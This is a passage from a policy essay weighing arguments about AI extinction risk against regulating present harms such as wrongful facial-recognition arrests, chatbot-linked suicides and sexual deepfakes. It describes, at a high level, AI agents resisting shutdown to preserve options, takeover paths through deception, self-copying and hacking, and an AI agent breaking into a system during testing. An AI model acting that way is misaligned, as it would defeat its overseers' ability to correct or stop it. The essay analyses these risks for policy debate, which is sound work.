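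Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would seek power. In the best-known result, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to reach valuable future states. They argue that, for most of the goals an agent could have, keeping its options open increases its power. Being switched off removes options, so many agents may resist it. Thorstad argues that this too falls short of catastrophic goal pursuit, because an agent can keep its options open without taking everyone else's away.

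His paper shows a gap in the leading arguments that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power, and it puts the burden of proof on people who predict a takeover. It does not show that AI systems will be safe.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

To cause human extinction, a hostile AI system would need a way to kill people on every continent, including those in very remote places. Sceptics argue that no known method could do this, so even a very capable system would be unlikely to succeed.

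Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, tested this claim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They chose three methods an AI system might use: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

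The researchers found nuclear war the least convincing route to human extinction. They judged that even if an AI system could fire all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and climate cooling would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, but an AI system could use several diseases or attack the survivors in other ways, as the drones do in "AI 2027". Geoengineering might also cause extinction if an AI system could manufacture enough of certain industrial gases, which trap heat thousands of times more effectively than carbon dioxide.

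According to the RAND team, an AI system would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, access to important physical systems such as factories or weapons, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it or failed to notice. The team concluded that such a threat would be immensely hard to create but "cannot be ruled out".

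That conclusion is modest, because the study examined what might be possible, not how likely it was, and it is very hard to rule out anything a hypothetical future technology might do. Still, the conclusion goes against The Korea Times, which cites unnamed technical analyses as finding extinction "all but implausible". It also complicates the position of Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford and thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. Mounk quotes him in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* as ranking the extinction risk from AI with the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan calls it a "made-up risk" that comes from films, and contrasts it with real dangers such as biological warfare. But biological warfare is one of the main ways an AI system, or a person using one, might kill huge numbers of people.

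A more serious limitation is that the physical argument concerns only extinction. A pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would be the worst disaster in human history, and an AI system would not have to kill anybody to take control from humanity permanently. The difficulty of killing the last few people is therefore little comfort to anyone who worries about catastrophic risk in general.

### Chances to intervene

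Richards and colleagues add in their Noema essay that an AI system could not overcome these obstacles without people noticing. They argue that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes through several stages that humans control, and that people could see the danger growing at each stage and stop it. They conclude that people can deal with the danger as it becomes real, without making extinction a global priority now.

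They reach this conclusion by considering the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. If it tried to kill everyone, it would soon stop working, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, just as people have reason to protect the plants that produce oxygen. This would change only if companies automated the entire supply chain, from mines and ships to power stations and chip factories. That would take a long time, particularly because robots are improving more slowly than software. AI also cannot hunt people unless governments give it control of weapons, and people can limit its effect on the environment because they decide how many data centres to build.

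Pinker made the argument more briefly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, writing that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

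Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally and divide opportunities to intervene into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence. They doubt the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and break into weapons systems through unknown software flaws. It could also copy itself to many places, or become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

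Their reasoning here is partly circular. They define a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, and then conclude that it could outwit people. Pinker objects that no real system would be good at everything. But Richards and colleagues also assume a superintelligence for the sake of argument, and they propose countering its manipulation by improving AI literacy and the tools that detect deception. Those measures might stop an ordinary scam, but it is hard to see why they would stop a system far better at persuasion than any human.

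Swoboda and colleagues see a more promising opportunity in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but it depends on two doubtful conditions. Developers would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they finished it, even though new models often have abilities that nobody predicted. Competing companies and countries would then have to agree to stop, but no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for that institute, so he is not neutral about arguments against its warnings.

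Recent events give the sceptics slightly more hope. The Korea Times notes that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI withheld its latest model because of safety concerns, and that the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary controls and outside audits. At least one company therefore noticed a danger and stopped a release, though it could change its mind, and its decision did not bind its competitors.

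Swoboda and colleagues also assess what they call the argument from human frailty, which holds that the real problem is people. It runs as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. Reducing these failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce them, whether or not AI could cause extinction.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

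The argument makes an important point, as the paper acknowledges, because better testing and more careful companies would reduce many different risks. But its last step is flawed, since someone may have to study how a takeover could happen to know which human failings matter most. Several research groups could also each behave sensibly and still create a danger if somebody combined their discoveries. A defender could call that carelessness too, but if every possible disaster counts as human error, the opening premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

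The paper adds that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. Experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so strongly about AI that at least one side must be badly wrong. With a superintelligence, people might have no chance to correct the error.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest case against alarm. In their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but they do so over decades and under human control. They reject the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species, and regard superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, as an incoherent idea.

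They divide technological progress into four parts. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use through society. Newspapers mostly report inventions, which can come quickly. But the authors argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, which spreads slowly, so society should have time to adapt.

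Their strongest evidence that AI use spreads slowly comes from areas where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as forecasts of crime or child abuse. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, Epic, an American health software company, sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

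Learning from real-world experience takes time too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player in only a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a broadly similar way, by collecting data as they drove, but took more than two decades because they could not safely crash millions of times.

Even where safety matters less, organisations have to change before they can make full use of a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, and the authors revised their position in 2026.

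In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could cause catastrophes and recommend *resilience*, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters than on making AI models refuse to write them, because a model often cannot tell an honest request from a dishonest one. They oppose *non-proliferation*, or restricting who may have powerful AI. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce as the technology becomes cheaper, and concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. If AI is normal technology, drastic measures to control a superintelligence would also worsen the ordinary problems AI brings, such as inequality.

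Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is less reassuring about people who do not care whether a system is safe. A criminal does not need to redesign a factory or wait for a regulator before using AI to attack a power grid. Some dangers also arise before a product reaches customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Resilience works well against recurring harms such as fraud, but it would be a weak defence against a new pathogen that spread faster than people could make a vaccine.

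The essay also gives less support to opponents of regulation than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation is one reason AI spreads slowly in dangerous areas, and that governments "can and must" regulate new high-risk uses as they appear. They also describe their forecast as the median outcome and do not estimate how probable other outcomes are. A supporter of precautionary rules could accept the forecast and still worry about the less likely outcomes.

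### Today's systems and later ones

The argument from unreliability applies only to current models, and it weakens whenever a new model makes fewer mistakes. AI's dependence on people for power and chips will probably last longer, because machines, mines and factories take years to build, but it would end in a fully automated economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers AI far more advanced than today's. They do not claim that progress will stop there, and they say they do not know what would come afterwards.

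Pinker's view of intelligence would apply to any future system. However well a machine reasoned, it would still need to learn about the world, and some experiments cannot be hurried. The physical obstacles to killing everyone would also remain, although the RAND study suggests that a sufficiently capable system might overcome them. The human frailty argument also applies to future systems, but it assumes that people can correct their failings in time.

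Thorstad's objection is also about systems that nobody has built, so it is more relevant to Coxon's fears than any list of current models' mistakes. If he is right, people who expect a takeover have to explain why a highly capable system would seek so much power. But an unproven danger may still be real, and Thorstad's argument doesn't establish how long a legislature can safely wait for proof.

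## The case for regulating present harms first

Whatever future systems may do, AI has already hurt people whom the law could help now. Many researchers and campaigners want lawmakers to start with those people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Present harms have known victims, such as a man whom police arrested by mistake.
2. They have causes that investigators can trace, such as a false match by facial recognition software.
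3. Governments already have remedies for them, including audits, compensation and bans on particular uses.
4. Extinction by AI has no victims, no observed cause and no tested remedy.
5. Legislators and regulators have limited time, so they should deal with present harms first.

Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender, a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, put the case most strongly in an early 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say the real threat is wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also list discrimination in housing and health care, software that underpays the workers it manages, and the often traumatic work of the contractors who label data for AI companies. They leave extinction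 off the list because they consider it a fantasy rather than a low priority.

Hanna and Bender's complaint is partly about evidence. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but it would not release or even describe the data, so nobody outside the company could check. They want lawmakers to rely instead on peer-reviewed research, including social science. Their claim that language models cannot reason looks weaker now, but the harms they list do not depend on it.

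The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she argues that systems already in use are more dangerous than hypothetical superintelligent ones "because they are real". A system does not need to be intelligent to endanger someone's life. Hospital software can leave a patient without care, and a self-driving car can fail to detect a pedestrian.

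Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan make a milder case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They want lawmakers to address existing harms first because people can reduce them now, whereas a runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody can predict. They also expect that a "rogue human" using AI will be able to cause any disaster a rogue AI might cause, and much earlier. They see dealing with today's harms as good practice too, since a society that neglects the AI it already has is unlikely to manage a more powerful kind. They still support "applying the precautionary principle" and taking concrete steps against risks that have not yet materialised.

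The argument returned after Coxon's resignation. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, complained about people wasting time on science fiction while generative AI was causing harm. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, wrote that the problems AI causes are widespread and multiplying, but that they don't include a "digital demon that kills us all". Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems*, which introduces Grossman's essay, concedes that existential risk deserves some attention. It adds that society already has proven ways to handle disruptive technology, and that people who oppose using them may find talk of an apocalypse convenient.

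The claims about victims, causes and remedies can be checked against particular cases, and they hold much better for some harms than for others.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters over a shop theft he had nothing to do with. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to an old driving-licence photo of him. He spent about 30 hours in custody, accused of stealing watches. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches, and that police had often skipped basic checks, such as looking into an alibi.

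The evidence of causation is strong because police records usually show that the software produced the suspect. But people also made mistakes. In Williams's case, a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft watched the video and then picked him out of a set of photographs, and detectives treated that identification as confirmation. The scale of the problem is less certain. Eight cases is a small number among the millions of arrests police make each year, but many forces do not tell defendants that they used the software, so other cases may have gone unnoticed.

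Most of the known victims are Black, which fits a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. The error rate was as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two faces, and the best software has improved since then.

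Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit, and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Other campaigners want to stop police from using the technology at all. Some American states and cities have already passed bans, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026). Detroit's rule would have protected Williams only if detectives had investigated properly after the match, whereas a ban would have protected him whatever they did. But under a ban, police would also lose whatever help the software gives them in solving crimes.

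### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with their son at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it.

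Causation is much harder to establish here than in the wrongful arrests. The chat logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but suicide usually has several causes, and people in a crisis may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many vulnerable users, some deaths would occur even if the chatbot had no effect or helped more people than it harmed. The lawsuits therefore cannot show whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

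A court only has to decide whether a product was defective and whether the defect contributed to one person's death. But the Setzer case will not answer those questions, because Character.AI and Google, both of which the family had sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

Campaigners have proposed age checks, parental controls, and a duty on companies to interrupt a conversation about suicide and direct the user to a crisis line. The crisis duty costs so little that it would be worth having even if chatbots contributed to only a few deaths. Banning teenagers from companion chatbots would need better evidence, because some lonely teenagers may benefit from them. Either law would be a precaution if passed before anyone had proved that chatbots cause the suspected harm, even though that harm is a present one.

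### Sexual deepfakes

In September 2023, more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that classmates had used an app to turn their social media photos into fake nudes. A youth court later gave 15 minors a year's probation. The practice became far more widespread around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and not every sexualised image is a nude, but the true number would be alarming even if the estimate were several times too high.

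Causation is clearest for this harm because the fake image is itself the injury and would not exist without the software. People could make such images by hand before, but it took skill and time, so few schoolchildren did.

The usual legal responses are criminal penalties for the person who makes or shares an image, damages for the victim, and a duty on websites to take images down. Wang and colleagues suggest that these may not be enough, because people can make the images instantly, cheaply and in huge numbers, which makes them hard to find and remove. They therefore discuss requiring image generators to include filters that block sexual images of real people. Users have found ways around existing filters, though the researchers think better ones are possible. Requiring filters regulates the technology itself, so someone who wants the law to concentrate on present harms can still support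 regulating the technology as well as how people use it.

### Automated decisions

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It accused tens of thousands of people, many of whom had to repay their benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount. When the state reviewed 22,427 accusations that MiDAS had made without human involvement, it found that 93 per cent were wrong. MiDAS, like the Dutch risk profiles, was nothing like a frontier model. The evidence that the system caused the harm is about as strong as it could be, because no official had made the decisions and the state later reversed them.

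The evidence about hiring is weaker. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its products had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the judge had not ruled on whether it did. A quick rejection suggests that software made the decision, but not that the applicant's age or race affected it.

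Reformers ask for audits, disclosure when an employer uses software, and a right to have a person review the decision because an applicant like Mobley sees only the rejection and would need data on thousands of others to detect a pattern. This kind of system is also comparatively easy to audit. As Wang and colleagues explain, a program that makes one sort of prediction has a clear target, so an auditor can set aside some cases with known outcomes and count how often the program gets them wrong for each group of people. That works well for fraud detection, where the state can investigate whether a claim was honest, but it is harder for hiring, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

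The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives a far deadlier example. It cites the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that Israel's army had used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza, then bombed many of them at home with their families. Abraham relied on unnamed intelligence officers. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts cross-check information. If his account is right, the software did what commanders wanted, so a rule designed to keep AI under human control would not have saved anyone. An audit designed for employers or welfare offices would not have either, and governments rarely let outsiders inspect their weapons.

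### Present harms that are also in doubt

*Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), published on 24 October, gives a longer list of harms. It includes sexual deepfakes, phishing scams (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), disinformation, surveillance, and the use of artists' and writers' work without permission. Marcus also fears that governments will subtly influence what language models say, and that people will surrender their own thinking to these models. He concludes that it is "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI has so far done society more harm than good.

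Some of these harms are better established than others. Nobody doubts that sexual deepfakes exist or hurt people. Phishing was common long before generative AI, so AI can account for only part of any increase. Courts are still deciding whether training a model on copyrighted work is illegal. Marcus also mentions a wave of hacking that some called "Black October", and quotes alarmed posts by Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and by Jason Clinton of Anthropic. In these posts, neither man said how many of the attackers used AI. Clinton wanted companies to spend more on basic security, not on AI, and expected the worst to last about 18 months.

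Marcus himself says that the effects on jobs have "mercifully" been more modest than some people expected. The best evidence of a large effect concerns young workers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records covering millions of Americans. It found that since late 2022 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update the gap was 19 per cent, although the paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

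AI may not be the whole explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. The Stanford economists tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same company, since a struggling firm should cut back on all of them. That helps, but a company can also cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

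It is easy to mistake a forecast for an observation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) separates observable AI risks, which it says need regulation now, from speculative ones, which include superintelligence. But it lists the current impact of job losses as "300M+ jobs at risk", which is a prediction about jobs that people still have. The paper also rates the concentration of power in a few AI companies as hard to address, although a main reason for regulating observable harms first is supposed to be that governments can remedy them.

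The evidence on El Louadi's speculative group has also changed. In November 2025 the paper reported that nobody had observed AI systems improving themselves without human direction. Ten months later, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down. He did not claim that AI could already do this alone, so the paper's statement may still be true. Even so, a regulator who sorted harms by the strength of the evidence would have to keep re-sorting them, and might well place AI-assisted hacking above job losses.

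### The same premise against new rules

Hanna, Bender and Buolamwini put present harms first because they want stronger duties on companies and better enforcement. Marcus went further in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) and called for a public boycott, arguing that the laboratories were already causing harm and that things could get much worse. On 5 October he argued that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

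Others start from the same premise and conclude that few new rules are necessary. They argue that if the real harms come from particular uses of AI, laws against fraud, discrimination and dangerous products already cover most of them. In their view, legislators can fill any gaps with rules on uses and should not regulate the models themselves.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, compares AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot make it incapable of harm without making it useless. Ng therefore argues that governments should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. LeCun thinks that rules on AI research would be counterproductive, and has compared fears of superintelligence to demanding rules on jet airliners in 1925. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called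 language models "quite stupid" in 2023, and warned that speculation about the distant future should not crowd out more immediate problems. LeCun also worked for Meta at the time. Meta gave away its most capable models, so rules that held developers responsible for later misuse would have been a particular problem for the company.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. By September 2026, however, he was telling developers who fear their own creation to stop building it and to give other companies the tools to defend themselves, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He complained that businesses were desperate for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and could not get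 it. He was asking the companies, not Congress, to deal with this immediate harm. But IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that addressed the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Trump went further on 14 September, when he dismissed AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" as a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, ABC News reports. He also claimed that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Galbraith (2026) in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*. Yet he conceded that "we have to be careful" in a call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as quoted in ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on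 stage call*. Taken literally, "all other things bad" would include wrongful arrests and deepfakes as well as extinction, which would leave no AI harms for the law to prioritize.

Some people who object to rules on models also oppose rules on uses. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms, which regulates uses. Cases like Mobley's also weaken the argument that existing law is enough. Discrimination in hiring has been illegal in the United States since the 1960s, but that does little to help an applicant who cannot find out how an employer's software scored him. Audit and disclosure requirements make the older law enforceable.

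Democrats have used the argument too. In 2024 several in Congress opposed a California bill on the safety of frontier models, complaining that it neglected harms such as job losses. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Perhaps unexpectedly, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* finds that Republican bills in Congress tend to cover the development of language models, while Democratic bills tend to cover what individuals do with them. Reason opposes much of this legislation because it thinks lawmakers are forgetting how much people stand to gain from AI.

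### When to regulate the technology itself

Wang and colleagues give the most careful defence of use-based regulation, though they do not conclude that developers should be left alone. A general-purpose model might discriminate when screening job applicants, include unsuitable content in children's stories, invent facts in legal documents or write insecure code for a programmer. A rule on the model would have to apply to all four uses, which share only technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

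Those properties are easy to measure but are poor indicators of danger. A threshold for computing power would exclude a small program that spreads misinformation and might cover a harmless climate model. Companies can also change their methods to avoid a rule. The researchers give the example of the European Union's strict rules on crops genetically altered with recombinant DNA techniques, which insert or combine chosen pieces of DNA. Some seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The rules didn't cover the resulting crops, although they may be as risky or riskier.

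Testing a general model before release has a similar problem. The model's behaviour depends on how customers adapt it and what they ask it to do, so a test of the model alone can miss the harm. The law has usually been reluctant to blame the maker of a general tool for what others do with it. Telephone companies, for example, are not held liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Ng makes a similar point about motors. But Wang and colleagues add that a few developers control the models everyone else relies on, and that these developers should not escape responsibility for harm that arises when others adapt or use their models.

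They would allow rules on the technology itself when three conditions are met:

- Rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself or the way someone has configured it.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it might do.

Nuclear power is their example of the first condition, because radioactive contamination can be so severe and lasting that it makes no sense to wait for it and punish someone afterward. They apply the same reasoning to general-purpose AI. They accept that it is nearly impossible to put a precise probability on events such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of control over an advanced system, but they think concern about such events justifies regulating the technology in advance. These four scholars of law and computing prefer to regulate uses,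 but they make an exception for the dangers that Hanna and Bender call imaginary.

Wang and colleagues recommend looking at every step that leads to a harm before deciding where to intervene. To make a biological weapon, a person needs an idea, the genetic data, a living sample, equipment, and the skill to grow, test and spread the pathogen. AI might help with the early steps by summarising research or suggesting unregulated ingredients, but the person would still need materials and a laboratory. Governments could therefore check orders for biological materials and license researchers who handle dangerous agents. These controls would apply whichever AI model a criminal had used. If AI begins to help people get around those physical barriers, the case for controlling the models becomes stronger.

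Rules on uses are harder to apply to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because it may do its damage during testing, which those rules do not cover. The first condition seems easier to meet for loss of control than for biological weapons. People will disagree about the second, because the researchers elsewhere ask for a risk to be "evidence-based" as well as plausible. A sceptic such as Pinker could accept all three conditions and say that extinction by a rogue AI does not meet the second.

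### Harms that have no victims yet

The argument for putting present harms first is weakest where it assumes that a harm deserves less regulation if it has not yet hurt anyone. Compensation and punishment require a victim, but most of the reforms that campaigners propose do not. The people already hurt are evidence of a danger, and the reforms protect others from it. A bias audit before an employer buys hiring software protects future applicants, and a requirement that chatbots respond to users in crisis protects teenagers who have not yet come to harm.

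Medicine went through this change in the twentieth century. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. From 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to hold back thalidomide, a sedative, because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects, which it went on to cause in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Congress passed the law only after people had died, but the law let Kelsey hold back a drug without waiting for it to harm anyone.

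LeCun's comparison with aviation also supports regulating early. He is right that nobody in 1925 could have written sensible rules for jet airliners. But in 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which introduced pilot licences and aircraft safety certificates, and later regulators built on that system when jets arrived. Today a manufacturer has to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The value of such checks depends on who carries them out. American regulators had left much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

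Nuclear power is an even clearer case of law that came before any victims. The United States began licensing commercial reactors under a 1954 act, three years before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened. Legislators, however, already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what radiation could do. Critics argue that nuclear regulation made reactors so expensive that countries burned more coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. Ng and LeCun could reasonably make a similar argument about medical advances that strict AI rules might delay.

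People also disagree about which dangers count as present. *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer*, in Current Affairs, still argues that society should put known problems ahead of purely speculative ones, but its writer no longer dismisses most of the large claims about AI as hype and now supports safety legislation. The article's examples of known problems include nuclear weapons, which have killed nobody in war since 1945. Nuclear war is a problem "in the here and now" because the weapons exist and people understand how they could be used. By that standard, a danger from AI could count as present before it harmed anyone, if someone could show how the harm would happen.

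Lawmakers also seem to have more time to address both kinds of harm than is sometimes claimed. American states considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Different officials also do different work. A labour inspector who checks hiring software would not otherwise be testing whether a frontier model can help make a pathogen. But most governments have little AI expertise, so a new agency might still have to choose what to do first.

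Future harms from AI have no victims yet, but the lack of a tested remedy for them is a better reason to regulate present harms first. Drug regulators can run trials, and engineers can bend a wing until it breaks. Tests of general-purpose models are much less reliable at predicting how the models will behave in practice, so a law that required a company to prove its model safe might demand something nobody yet knows how to do. Michigan, by contrast, could have avoided most of its false accusations by having an official check each one before sending it.

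## The case for precautionary rules despite doubt

A person can believe that AI will probably never cause a catastrophe and still want rules now to prevent one. Supporters of early AI rules reason much as people do when they insure their homes. Most homeowners don't expect to make a claim, but they buy insurance because a fire could ruin them, the premium won't, and nobody will sell them cover once the house is burning.

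The comparison with fire insurance is imperfect because insurers set premiums using records of many thousands of fires, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. A badly designed rule could also cost a great deal without preventing anything.

### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and philosophers discuss decisions like this in terms of the *precautionary principle*, which has many versions. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige a government to take any particular action. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, has criticised precautionary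 thinking for more than twenty years, but his *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) called weak versions sensible. For example, a regulator may reasonably limit low-level exposure to a suspected carcinogen before anyone has established beyond dispute that it causes cancer.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It said that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that those who want to carry out the activity should bear the burden of proof. Under a strong principle, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Under a weak one, a legislature could act without proof that the model was dangerous, but would not have to. The difference is large in practice because nobody can yet prove that a frontier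 model is safe or dangerous, so whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

Sunstein has also complained that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because everyone already accepts that governments may act without complete proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel counters that even the weak version rules out decision methods that lead to inaction whenever evidence is missing, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot begin without numerical probabilities. Politicians sometimes cite missing evidence as a reason not to regulate AI, so the weak version has some practical use.

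In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law, and combine it with states' duty under human rights law to protect life. Since the chance of extinction by AI is not zero, they conclude, states must act to reduce it. Their appeal to precaution is the most doubtful step because, as they acknowledge, lawyers still disagree about what it requires of states. Their conclusion also leaves governments free to choose between very different measures, from a reporting requirement to a ban.

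### Planning for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates a more exact form of precaution with a choice. Option A gets you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B looks wiser because its worst outcome is so much better. The *maximin rule*, short for maximising the minimum, is to always pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

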